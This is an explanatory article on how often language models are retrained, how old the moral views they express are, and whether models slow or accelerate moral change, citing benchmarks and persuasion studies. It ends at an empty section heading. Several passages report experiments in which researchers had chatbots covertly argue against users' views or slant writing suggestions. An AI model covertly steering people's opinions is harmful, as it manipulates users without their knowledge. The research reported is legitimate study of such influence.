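# Retraining frequency and data recency in language models: between moral stagnation and runaway drift

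## How do a society's moral views get into a language model and back out again?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of human writing. That writing contains the moral opinions of the people who wrote it and much that they took for granted, and the model picks up both. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn these models into assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people consult about recipes, contracts, illnesses and sometimes moral questions. The answers keep reflecting those opinions and assumptions until the developer replaces the model with a version trained on newer text.

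A model that is never updated might keep repeating one period's opinions to people who would otherwise have moved on. Updating it often could reduce that risk, but it would then learn from text that earlier models have already influenced, and each round might push opinion further in whatever direction it was going. How often to update a model, and on what data, therefore seems to be a moral question as well as an engineering one.

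### One question round the loop

Eating meat is a convenient example because most people accept it, a vocal minority objects to it, and researchers have asked both people and models about it.

Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (2026) reports that 96 percent of US adults regard eating meat as morally acceptable or as not a moral issue, which leaves at most 4 percent who call it wrong. Very little of what the 96 percent write about meat is moral argument. They write recipes, restaurant reviews and jokes about barbecues, which imply that eating meat is acceptable without stating it. The objectors probably write far more per person about the ethics of meat. The text therefore doesn't reflect how common each view is. Objectors barely appear in writing about food in general, but they may well be over-represented in writing about whether eating meat is wrong.

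Next, a developer collects the text. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (the report on training and testing released with the model) lists public web pages gathered by Anthropic's own crawler, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. OpenAI's public summary of the training content of GPT-6 Astra adds captions and transcripts from audio and video. Developers report a *data cutoff*, the date after which no text was included in the training data. Most of the text is older than that, and the date that a model's answers match best on a given subject (its effective cutoff) is often earlier too.

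*Pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, then teaches the model to predict this text. The program works through a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its internal numbers so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of methods for updating models, give the quantity that training drives down:

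loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage, the sum runs over all of them, and P is the probability that the model gave to the token at position t, given everything before it. Suppose the passage contains the sentence "For Sunday lunch we roasted a chicken". A model that gave "chicken" a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of about 0.7 on that word, and a model that gave it 0.05 gets about 3.0. Although the formula doesn't measure whether anyone ought to roast chickens, the lowest penalty goes to the model that best captures how people write about lunch, and they write as though eating a chicken needed no defence.

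A freshly pretrained model can only continue a text. *Post-training* is the later training, on example answers, ratings or written principles, that shapes how the model responds. Chen and colleagues divide it into fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce good answers to instructions, and alignment, where it learns from human feedback to give answers people prefer. Developers also write down the behaviour they are aiming for. Anthropic trains its models towards a document it calls Claude's constitution, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Post-training can substantially change how a model handles the meat question. If raters dislike lectures, the model learns to provide a lamb recipe without moral commentary. If the written rules call for balance on contested questions, it learns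 to answer a user who asks whether eating lamb is wrong with the arguments on both sides, whatever their proportions in the training text.

All this takes time, so a model's training data is already some months old when the model is released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026, and OpenAI published the model's system card on September 3, four months later. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, that model has training data up to January 2026 and came out on June 9. The gap then widens for as long as people keep using the model. Anthropic has said it will not retire Fable 5 before June 9, 2027, when the model's newest training text will be more than sixteen months old.

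In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to label 1,003 short first-person remarks about using animals as morally wrong or morally acceptable. In one remark, the speaker loves goose liver and does not care how it is produced. On average, the models labelled 28 percent of the remarks about meat as wrong, compared with 30 percent for leather, 38 percent for hunting and 49 percent for fur. This order broadly follows Western norms. Americans also view fur differently from meat. In a May 2026 poll, reported in Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, only 57 percent accepted buying clothes made of fur.

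The 28 percent is not directly comparable with Pew's 4 percent, so it doesn't show that models judge eating meat more harshly than Americans do. Pew asked about eating meat in general, whereas some of the benchmark's remarks also express indifference to how the animal fared. The models also had no option to answer that the matter was not a moral one. The ranking is more reliable, and it matches public opinion in that eating meat was both the practice the models condemned least and the one most widely accepted by the people around them.

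The model's answers can then end up in the training data for its next version. For example, a food writer might publish a column drafted with a model's help, which a crawler then collects. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes other ways this happens. The workers who label and rate training examples sometimes have a model do the job, or hold opinions influenced by their own use of models. Developers also train on synthetic text deliberately, and when they want to exclude machine-written text, they have trouble detecting it.

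Better detection of machine-written text would not break the loop, however. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that models can change people's views before they write anything. Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot about veal, changes her mind, and writes a letter to her newspaper without any help. A filter for machine text will not catch the letter, and should not, because she wrote it, but the opinion in it is no longer independent of the model. Filtering, or paying people to write new text, can keep machine-written prose out of a collection, but it cannot undo the influence that models have already had on the human authors.

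Researchers anticipated this feedback loop before chat assistants were common. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) imagined that models could perpetuate certain norms, people could adopt those norms in their own language, and the norms could then become more prominent in the next round of training data. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, compare the process to an echo chamber. The individual steps have better support than the loop as a whole. *The social consequences of AI delegation* says that no one has yet studied the full loop, in which models make people's writing more alike and are then trained on that writing.

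### What counts as retraining

Several layers shape the answer a user gets about meat, and the developer can change some of them far faster than others.

| Part of the system | What it contributes | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Most of what the model has learned about how people write and think | When the developer trains on newer text, at great expense |
| Post-training data | Tone, willingness to take sides, habits of answering | With many new versions, even if the pretraining data stay the same |
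| Written rules | The behaviour that post-training aims at | Whenever the developer revises them, though the model must then learn the revision |
| System prompt | Instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation | The same day |
| Live web search | Pages retrieved while the model is answering | By the minute |

Cost explains most of the difference in update frequency. Chen and colleagues judge full retraining too expensive for frequent updates, so many researchers work on continuing the pretraining of an existing model with new text, at the risk that it forgets some of the old. Changing a system prompt costs almost nothing by comparison. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a passage from Claude Opus 5's system prompt. It states that Anthropic suspended access to two related models in June 2026 because of US export controls, notes that this happened after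 the model's training cutoff, and instructs the model to search for anything newer. The passage gave the model this fact without retraining. Written rules are revised on a separate schedule. OpenAI has said that it will keep revising the Model Spec and will not announce every update in a blog post.

A new version number does not always mean more recent training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the same cutoff, January 2026, for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives Fable 5.2 a cutoff of June 2026, the same as Fable 5.1.

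Retraining here means releasing a version that has learned from newer data, normally newer pretraining text. Some experiments instead add fresh human opinions through post-training, which also counts. A revised rulebook, a longer system prompt or a web search does not count, although any of them may change an answer about meat more than a year of new text would. The *retraining interval* is the time between one deployed version and the next that has learned from newer data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page dates that release to September 1, 2026, so the interval from Fable 5 was twelve weeks, during which the cutoff moved forward five months. Fable 5.2 did not end the interval that began with Fable 5.1.

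### Stagnation, drift and lock-in

Moral views change without computers, as people argue, scandals break, and children disagree with their parents and outlive them. Weidinger and colleagues mention a small, quick change in English. Speakers used to call an unknown doctor or lawyer "he" by default, but many now say "she" or "they". In 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, Merriam-Webster made the singular "they" its word of the year.

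*Moral stagnation* is a state in which a model's fixed stances slow or stop a change in a society's moral views that would otherwise have happened. If Americans still accept eating meat in 2046 because they like it, that is not moral stagnation. An outdated model is not enough to cause stagnation either. Anthropic's list of cutoffs still includes Claude Opus 3, with data up to August 2023, but a firm that used it to sort invoices would not slow any change in people's moral views.

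*Runaway drift* is a change in moral views that grows from one retraining to the next because each model learns from text that earlier models influenced. A fast change in views is not enough to show that this is happening. Gallup found that in the year to May 2026, the share of Americans who call a behaviour morally acceptable fell by six to nine points for five of the 20 behaviours it tracks, including birth control and gambling. Chatbots were widely used throughout that year, but there is some reason to doubt that they caused the falls. The falls ran against two decades of growing acceptance, and most of a model's training text would have reflected that earlier trend. Acceptance of divorce also rose 12 points among Republicans while it fell 14 among independents, which one model repeating the same stance to everybody would be unlikely to produce. This is weak evidence, however, because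 figures for party groups in a single poll are noisy.

*Value lock-in* is a state in which one set of values becomes dominant and very hard to reverse. Stagnation may end when the developer replaces the model or the public stops listening to it, and drift may end when somebody notices and corrects the training data. Under lock-in, such corrections no longer work. Good values can be locked in too. A society that locked in a humane view of animals would lose much of its ability to find out where that view was mistaken.

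In the literature, lock-in can come from leaving a model unchanged or from a process that includes updating it. Weidinger and colleagues describe an unchanged model that preserves what the theorist Donna Haraway called a "frozen moment", and they propose to keep updating it with broader and more recent data. Qiu and colleagues describe a feedback loop that runs through the updates themselves, as models absorb human beliefs, reinforce them and absorb them again.

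### Three settings and a simple expectation

A developer who wanted to steer between these outcomes could adjust three settings: the retraining interval, the gap between the training cutoff and the day someone uses the model, and *recency weighting*, which means giving newer text a larger share of training than its share of all available text. If the past year supplied a tenth of the available text and the developer let it fill three tenths of the training, recent opinion about meat would count for three times its natural share. Developers can change each setting independently, though talk of "frequent updates" tends to blur them together. For example, a company could retrain every month on text that stops two years back, or once every five years on text that runs up to the week before.

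In the simplest account, rare updates cause stagnation and frequent updates cause drift. Suppose acceptance of eating meat is falling by one point a year. A model used for ten years without retraining ends up ten points behind, and if people defer to it, their views will change more slowly than they otherwise would. A model retrained every year never falls far behind, but it learns from what people wrote after consulting last year's model. If that model's answers slightly exaggerated the trend, this year's text will exaggerate it too. If this account is right, some retraining interval between these extremes should be safe.

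This picture assumes that people move towards the answers they get, and that training text, rather than post-training or a written rulebook, determines those answers. The part about drift also assumes that more rounds of retraining have a larger total effect. They may not, because retraining twice as often gives each model half as long to influence what people write before the next one is trained on it.

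## How old are the moral views that a deployed model expresses?

The moral views a model expresses may be older than its data cutoff. A model with a cutoff of June 2026 has also learned from 1998 newspaper columns about abortion, 2009 forum arguments and many copies of both. Its answers might resemble the opinions of any of those years, or a mixture that no society ever held.

### Finding the date that a model matches best

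Developers usually report one cutoff for a whole model, but that date can be badly wrong for a particular source. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced the *effective cutoff*, which is the date of the version of a source that the model matches best. Wikipedia is well suited to measuring this because it keeps old versions of its pages. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly copies of about 5,000 of its most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023.

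Cheng and colleagues then fed the opening of each copy to a model and recorded the perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss that training minimizes. It is 2 if the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.5, and 20 if the probability is 0.05. They averaged the scores for each month, leaving out the most extreme. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

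Models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text from 2020, best matched the Wikipedia of March 2020, which is also the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. RedPajama, an open model from 2023, best matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019, even though its developers had included a copy from March 2023.

RedPajama's training data are public, so Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia articles in the data were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a regularly published copy of a large part of the web. A crawl made in 2023 includes old versions of Wikipedia articles that are still online on other sites. The software used to remove duplicates missed many near-copies, including a pair that differed only in spacing, so an old version of an article could appear several times, while the March 2023 version usually appeared once. The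 developers of another model, FalconRW, had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but their model still matched the Wikipedia of about January 2020.

Moral arguments probably accumulate in the same way. A column defending fur farming stays online after its readers have changed their minds, and other sites may copy it. But people write far more online now than in 2005, which makes the average text more recent. It is hard to guess from Wikipedia alone which effect is larger.

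### Recent facts and older habits

The mismatch persists in newer models. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the Wikipedia test on five open models with December 2023 cutoffs. The best matches fell between September 2018 and November 2020.

They also devised a test based on grammar. They gave each model the words "In 2015 there", varied the year, and checked whether the model was more likely to continue with a past-tense verb such as "was" or a present or future one such as "is" or "will". The first year for which the past tense is no longer more likely is taken as the model's present. Across 13 models, this year was within about ten months of the data cutoff on average, compared with 2.7 years for the Wikipedia test. A single model can therefore have several ages. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has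 data up to December 2023, but it changes tense at 2022 and best matches Wikipedia as it was in May 2019.

Tests of factual knowledge give still other dates. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events and looked for sudden drops in answer quality. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. The model's declared cutoff was January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model on text up to early 2023 and then added a limited amount of newer material. That is possible, but models from Google, Mistral and Moonshot show a drop in the same month, which would be an odd coincidence if each drop reflected its own company's training schedule. The questions may simply get harder at that point, or the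 companies may have used similar web data.

The newest models can answer questions about facts from close to their reported cutoffs. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, sorted by the month in which each fact became public. The measured cutoff is the first month in which accuracy has fallen to its final low level. This was June 2026 for both Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which matches Haiku's reported cutoff and is about two months after Astra's. However, Haiku 5.5's accuracy had been falling since October 2025, so its coverage of the last months was patchy.

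A model's moral views are harder to date than its knowledge of events. A model can learn about an interest-rate decision from a few reports, which must have been written after the decision. An opinion about divorce has no such starting date. Text from 1995, 2010 and 2025 can all influence it, so a model could know last month's news while describing divorce much as people did fifteen years ago. To find out whether models do this, researchers need a record of what people thought in each year.

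### Comparing models with old and new surveys

The World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme have asked people in many countries the same questions for decades. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) uses their results to build a benchmark of 10,360 pairs from 72 countries. Each pair holds the answers to one question in one country in two different years between 1985 and 2022. The researchers asked six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3, to estimate the percentage of people who chose each answer, once for the earlier year, once for the later year and once without naming a year.

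To score an estimate, they needed a distance between two sets of percentages. Comparing the most popular answers would not do, because in 68 percent of the pairs where opinion had shifted, the most popular answer stayed the same. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people would have to move along the scale of answers to turn one set of percentages into the other. For a question with K evenly spaced answers, it is:

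W = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ |F₁(j) − F₂(j)|

F₁(j) is the share of people in the first set who chose answer j or an earlier one, and F₂(j) is the same share in the second set. The sum runs from the first answer to the second-to-last. W is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when everybody has moved from one end of the scale to the other.

One of the benchmark's examples is a survey question from Bangladesh about whether army rule was a good way to govern the country. The columns for the two years show running totals.

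| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 12.1 |
| Very good or fairly good | 6.8% | 39.0% | 32.2 |
| Anything but very bad | 29.9% | 61.2% | 31.3 |

The differences add up to 75.6 points, and dividing by three gives 25.2, or a W of about 0.25. The average respondent had moved a quarter of the way along the scale, although "very bad" was still the most common answer. Shifts this large are rare, with W below 0.10 for almost four pairs in five and at least 0.20 for only 390 pairs.

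ChronoCulture opens with the example of abortion in Canada. Canadians' answers on the subject changed markedly between the 1999 and 2022 surveys, but when the researchers asked Llama 3.3 for the Canadian answers in each of those years, it produced nearly the same percentages. A lack of recent data cannot explain this, since Pęzik and colleagues' test puts Llama 3.3's knowledge cutoff at about October 2023, after both surveys.

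If a model gives one estimate for two years, its two errors must add up to at least the difference between the surveys from those years. Suppose Canadian opinion moved by 0.24 between 1999 and 2022. An estimate that fits 2022 perfectly is then wrong by 0.24 for 1999, and one equally far from both surveys is wrong by at least 0.12 for each. Saha and colleagues count an estimate as accurate if it is within 0.10 of the survey. When they used each model's undated estimate for both years, none of the pairs with the largest shifts had accurate estimates for both. The estimates for named years did a little better and were accurate for both years in 10 to 20 percent of these pairs.

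The Canadian example shows that Llama 3.3 barely distinguishes the two periods, but it doesn't show which period the model's answers reflect. The undated estimates are more useful for this, since people seldom specify a year when they ask a chatbot about abortion. Saha and colleagues excluded the quarter of cases in which a model's undated estimate was furthest from every available survey, so that estimates that were simply inaccurate would not be counted as outdated. In the remaining cases, the newest survey was the closest match only 46 to 48 percent of the time, depending on the model, and the oldest was closest 37 to 38 percent of the time.

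Llama 3.3's undated estimates were closest to the newest survey only slightly more often than chance would predict. On questions with exactly two surveys, the newest was closest 55 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. On questions with three or more, it was closest 36 percent of the time, against 31 percent. These figures don't show that models hold outdated views on half of all questions, because picking a survey at random would also often miss the newest one. The method is also imprecise. The estimates typically missed even the nearest survey by 0.05 to 0.08, so if opinion on a question moved by only 0.04, the error can easily put the estimate closer to the wrong survey.

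Questions on which opinion clearly moved are therefore better evidence. Saha and colleagues excluded pairs with hardly any change, then checked whether each of a model's two dated estimates was closer to the survey for its own year. Both were in only 9 to 15 percent of pairs. In 80 to 87 percent, both estimates were closer to the same survey, which was the newer one only slightly more often than the older one. Among the largest shifts, models were accurate for the newer year alone in 33 to 41 percent of pairs, and for the older year alone in 26 to 31 percent. Models thus lean towards recent opinion, but they describe the earlier society better on a sizeable minority of the questions where societies changed most.

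Naming a year does little to correct this. On average, it improved about as many estimates as it worsened. For the largest shifts, naming the older year brought the estimate closer by 0.03 to 0.05, while naming the newer year made almost no difference. Adding "in 2022" to a question about abortion is therefore unlikely to produce more recent opinions. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar pattern in grammar. When they told models in a system prompt that it was a different year, the models stated that year 95 percent of the time but changed their verb tenses to match only 2 percent of the time.

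When attitudes to family life had shifted a lot, the models moved their estimates in the right direction 94 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for democracy and social inequality. Where attitudes were stable, the models were about as accurate for the Middle East and North Africa as for Western countries. But where World Values Survey answers had shifted a lot, they got both years right in 35 percent of Western cases and only 16 percent of Middle Eastern and North African ones. Outdated estimates of public morals are therefore probably a bigger problem for users in the Middle East and North Africa than for users in Western countries.

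### Why another study finds models up to date

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with survey responses to 75 questions that appear in all of the last three rounds of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2005 to 2022. They scored similarity as 1 minus the same kind of distance that ChronoCulture uses, averaged over all the questions. Both models were closest to the latest round.

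The averaging explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a model is closer to the newest survey by 0.15 on four questions, and closer to an older one by 0.02 on six. On average, the model is closer to the newest survey by 0.048, but it is closer to the older one on six of the ten questions. Liu and colleagues report the average, while ChronoCulture's 46 to 48 percent is a count, so both results can be correct for the same model.

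Liu and colleagues kept only countries whose answers a model matched about as well as the worldwide average of human answers did, with the two scores within 0.02 of each other. They seem to have chosen the countries using scores from the latest round, which would favour that round in the comparison that followed. They also measured the spread of answers a model gives to a question such as whether abortion is justifiable, whereas ChronoCulture measures a model's estimate of how Canadians would answer. The first measure is closer to a view the model expresses, because a model can report that most Canadians held some opinion in 1999 without recommending it.

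A third comparison gives different results depending on whether countries are averaged or counted individually. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) placed 40 countries on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression. Four models then answered the same ten survey items for each country, with no year named in the prompt. Averaged over the 36 countries that had moved noticeably, every model was closest to the latest survey. But when countries were counted individually, the latest survey was the best match for only 36 percent of them with Claude Opus 4.8, 42 percent with GPT-5.5 and about 57 percent with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus.

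Daryani and colleagues calculate an average lag of 4.5 years for Gemini and 7.0 for Claude. They measure it back from each country's latest survey, which for most countries dates from 2017 to 2020. Taken at face value, these figures imply that Claude Opus 4.8, with training data up to January 2026, was describing countries roughly as they were in the early 2010s.

That figure is probably too high. A model's answer can only be matched to the latest survey or an earlier one, so every error counts as a lag. Choosing a survey at random would produce an average lag of one round for a country surveyed three times, and one and a half rounds for a country surveyed four times. Claude's average was 0.97 rounds, which is not much better. The results for Gemini and Qwen, at about 0.7 rounds, are harder to attribute to chance.

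The survey data are also several years old. Canada's most recent interviews for the World Values Survey took place in 2020, and ChronoCulture contains nothing after 2022. A 2026 model that matches the latest round might be four years behind or current, and these data cannot show which. None of the three comparisons would reflect the falls in moral acceptance that Gallup recorded in the year to May 2026.

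A model's moral views can be no more recent than its reported cutoff, and they may be several years older. If so, retraining more often may update them less than the cutoff dates suggest. The cutoff advanced by five months between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which is little compared with a lag of even two or three years. The old text that the developer keeps also limits the influence of the new text.

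### What the cutoff does by itself

All three survey comparisons use finished assistants, so they can't separate the effect of the training text from that of post-training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models match recent opinion partly because present-day people's ratings shape them.

The effects of pretraining and post-training can be partly separated in OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers released versions from different points in training. The date implied by the model's grammar came from the pretraining text. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year at which the smaller version changes tense moved from 2021 to 2023 when the developers switched to a second collection of pretraining text, before any post-training. The date the model stated when asked outright for the current year came from post-training. Its answers averaged between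 2011 and 2016 after pretraining, and settled on 2023 only once the developers had fine-tuned it on example answers.

Moral views may divide in a similar way. The assumptions a model makes when it writes a recipe or a wedding speech could depend on when its pretraining text was written, while its replies to direct questions about meat or divorce could depend on the example answers. This is only an analogy, since the experiment was about calendar years.

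A more direct test would be to train a model only on text from before a chosen date and ask it moral questions. Researchers in finance already restrict training data by date, because predicting a market crash is not a fair test for a model trained on accounts of it. Li and colleagues mention one such date-limited model, DatedGPT. Researchers could train a series of models on text ending in, say, 1980, 2000 and 2020, ask each about abortion, and compare the answers with surveys from the same years. The example answers used in post-training would need the same date limit. Otherwise, fine-tuning could still teach a model whose pretraining text ended in 1980 to discuss abortion in the terms of 2026.

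## Can a widely used model that is never updated slow moral change?

An outdated model does moral damage only if it affects people's views. Bender, Gebru and colleagues suspected that it would. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) describes a risk called *value-lock*, in which software built on a language model keeps presenting an older, less inclusive picture of society as normal while society changes. This is moral stagnation, and it becomes value lock-in only if replacing the model no longer helps.

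### The argument from social movements

Social movements work partly by changing how people describe events. Bender and colleagues' main example is Black Lives Matter, the American movement against police violence towards Black people. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered more shootings of Black people, and covered them sooner. They also created or updated articles about earlier shootings, which connected separate incidents into one history. A model trained on an older copy of Wikipedia would have missed most of this.

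The #MeToo movement challenged sexual behaviour by powerful men that people had considered appropriate, or had blamed on women. A developer who builds a filter for inappropriate messages has to define "inappropriate", and a definition learned from text written before the movement would reflect the older view.

Weidinger and colleagues added the example of "queer", which most people regarded as a slur until LGBT people reclaimed it as a name for themselves. A model that had learned only the older use might steer writers away from the word. They also pointed out that developers commonly set models to output the single most probable word each time. If 70 percent of the training text calls an unknown doctor "he", a model set this way will write "he" every time.

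The obvious remedy is to retrain the model. Weidinger and colleagues cite experiments in which models were worse at predicting text written after their training period. Training them on newer text helped, but making them larger did not. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models fully and often enough to keep up. Developers now update their models more often than this suggests, though not necessarily by retraining from scratch.

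Another of their worries holds up better today. News outlets tend to cover dramatic protests more than peaceful ones, and movements that the press ignores leave little text behind. Retraining a model, however often, cannot teach it about a movement that hardly anyone has written about.

Neither paper measured the effect on society. For a fixed model to slow a change in moral views, the views it expresses must be out of date, many people must use it for a long time, its answers must affect what they think or write, and nothing else can cancel the effect. The comparisons with old surveys suggest that models are out of date on some questions, but whether they slow moral change depends on the other three conditions.

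### How many people a model reaches, and for how long

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. Few of their conversations are likely to concern moral controversies. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. Abortion came up in 0.04 percent of conversations and immigration in 0.3 percent. If each of OpenAI's weekly users had one conversation a week and raised abortion at the same rate, it would still come up in 480,000 conversations a week. Moral assumptions also reach people through conversations about other things, such as what to cook.

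Commercial models stay in service for a short time compared with how long moral change takes. OpenAI announces in advance when it will remove each model from its API, the service other companies use to build its models into their products. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* lists April 2025 release dates for both o3 and GPT-4.1, with shutdown dates of December 11, 2026 for o3 and January 14, 2027 for GPT-4.1, about 20 and 21 months later. Under OpenAI's own schedule, the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 will be available for less than 17 months.

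Users sometimes want to keep using an old model. OpenAI began withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, but restored access after some paying users asked for more time to move their work to another model. It scheduled the model's final removal from ChatGPT for February 13, 2026, and left it available through the API.

Retiring a model doesn't guarantee newer views, because its replacement may have no newer training data. Even so, two years is a short time to hold back a moral change that may take a generation. A hosted model that is never updated is mostly hypothetical.

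Downloadable models are the exception, because their developers cannot recall them. Meta released Llama 3.1 for people to download and run on their own computers. A copy of the small version running in 2040 would still have no training data from after December 2023. Most people would have switched to a better model by then, but a company that built a product on the old one might keep it for as long as it worked, and its customers might not know which model they were using.

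### What models can do when told to persuade

The most impressive evidence of influence comes from models instructed to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK rate their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a model or a human, and rate it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, the models raised agreement by about 13 points. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, and ordinary people recruited online raised it by 4.7.

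The models won largely by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. A model was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

A model with an outdated view of divorce hasn't been instructed to persuade anyone. It won't write 300 words defending that view unless somebody asks, and perhaps not even then. These results therefore show how much a model's text can change people's views in favourable conditions, but they are a poor guide to what an outdated model does by default.

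Velez and colleagues tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

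The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument's effect corresponds to 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation's effect corresponds to 21 points.

Part of the explanation is that the covert argument rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further. A passing mention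 probably persuades much less than a sustained discussion.

This covert chatbot's 1-point effect is hard to apply to an outdated model. An outdated model does not look for chances to persuade people, which should make its effect weaker. But it would push everyone in the same direction, and on many subjects at once, whereas Velez and colleagues' chatbot pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions, so much of its effect on national opinion would have cancelled out.

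### Influence without an argument

In a smaller test on the same service, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A user who asks about divorce and gets an answer with a settled slant is in roughly the same situation, but in this test the slant was still deliberate and the researchers had chosen the subject.

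Writing assistants can influence people's views without discussing the topic with them. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

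*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) extended this to issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, with 2,582 participants. If someone typed "In my view", the assistant might suggest an ending that argued against the death penalty. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw such suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale, including people who accepted none of them. The suggestions had less effect when participants read them as ordinary text.

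*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People who write with an assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the assistant's. This happens whether the assistant's slant is explicit or implicit, so it could also happen with a model that is merely out of date.

A chatbot can also influence people's decisions through framing alone. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change US defence spending after talking to either a neutral chatbot or one that framed the issue around particular values. The framing changed the budgets they chose.

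In all these experiments the researchers gave the model its slant. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, came closest to testing a model that expresses whatever views it has. They asked GPT-4o to summarise the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. They had 1,912 Americans read either its accurate summaries or Wikipedia's, and asked for their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), GPT-4o's readers averaged 3.57 and Wikipedia's 3.47.

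Several of these experiments used five-point scales, which allows a rough comparison.

| Experiment | What people saw | Did researchers give the model a side? | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, one conversation | An open argument against their view | Yes | 0.49 |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Suggested endings for their own sentences | Yes | Almost 0.5 |
| Shu and colleagues | Summaries of two historical events | No | 0.10 |
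| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks | Passing mentions of basic income | Yes | 0.05 |

GPT-4o's unprompted slant shifted opinion about twice as much as eight weeks of deliberate but covert argument. This is probably because everyone in the history experiment read about the relevant subject just before answering, while many users of the covert chatbot never saw the argument. How directly people engage with a subject may therefore matter more than whether the persuasion is deliberate.

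A slant is not the same as an outdated view, though. GPT-4o's summaries made readers more liberal than Wikipedia's did, which would speed up moral change in a country already becoming more liberal. The experiments also tested whether a model can change opinions, whereas stagnation means that opinions stay the same when they would otherwise have changed. To test for stagnation, researchers could choose a subject on which views were changing, give some people an old model and others a new one, and follow both groups for years.

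### Words that spread from models to people

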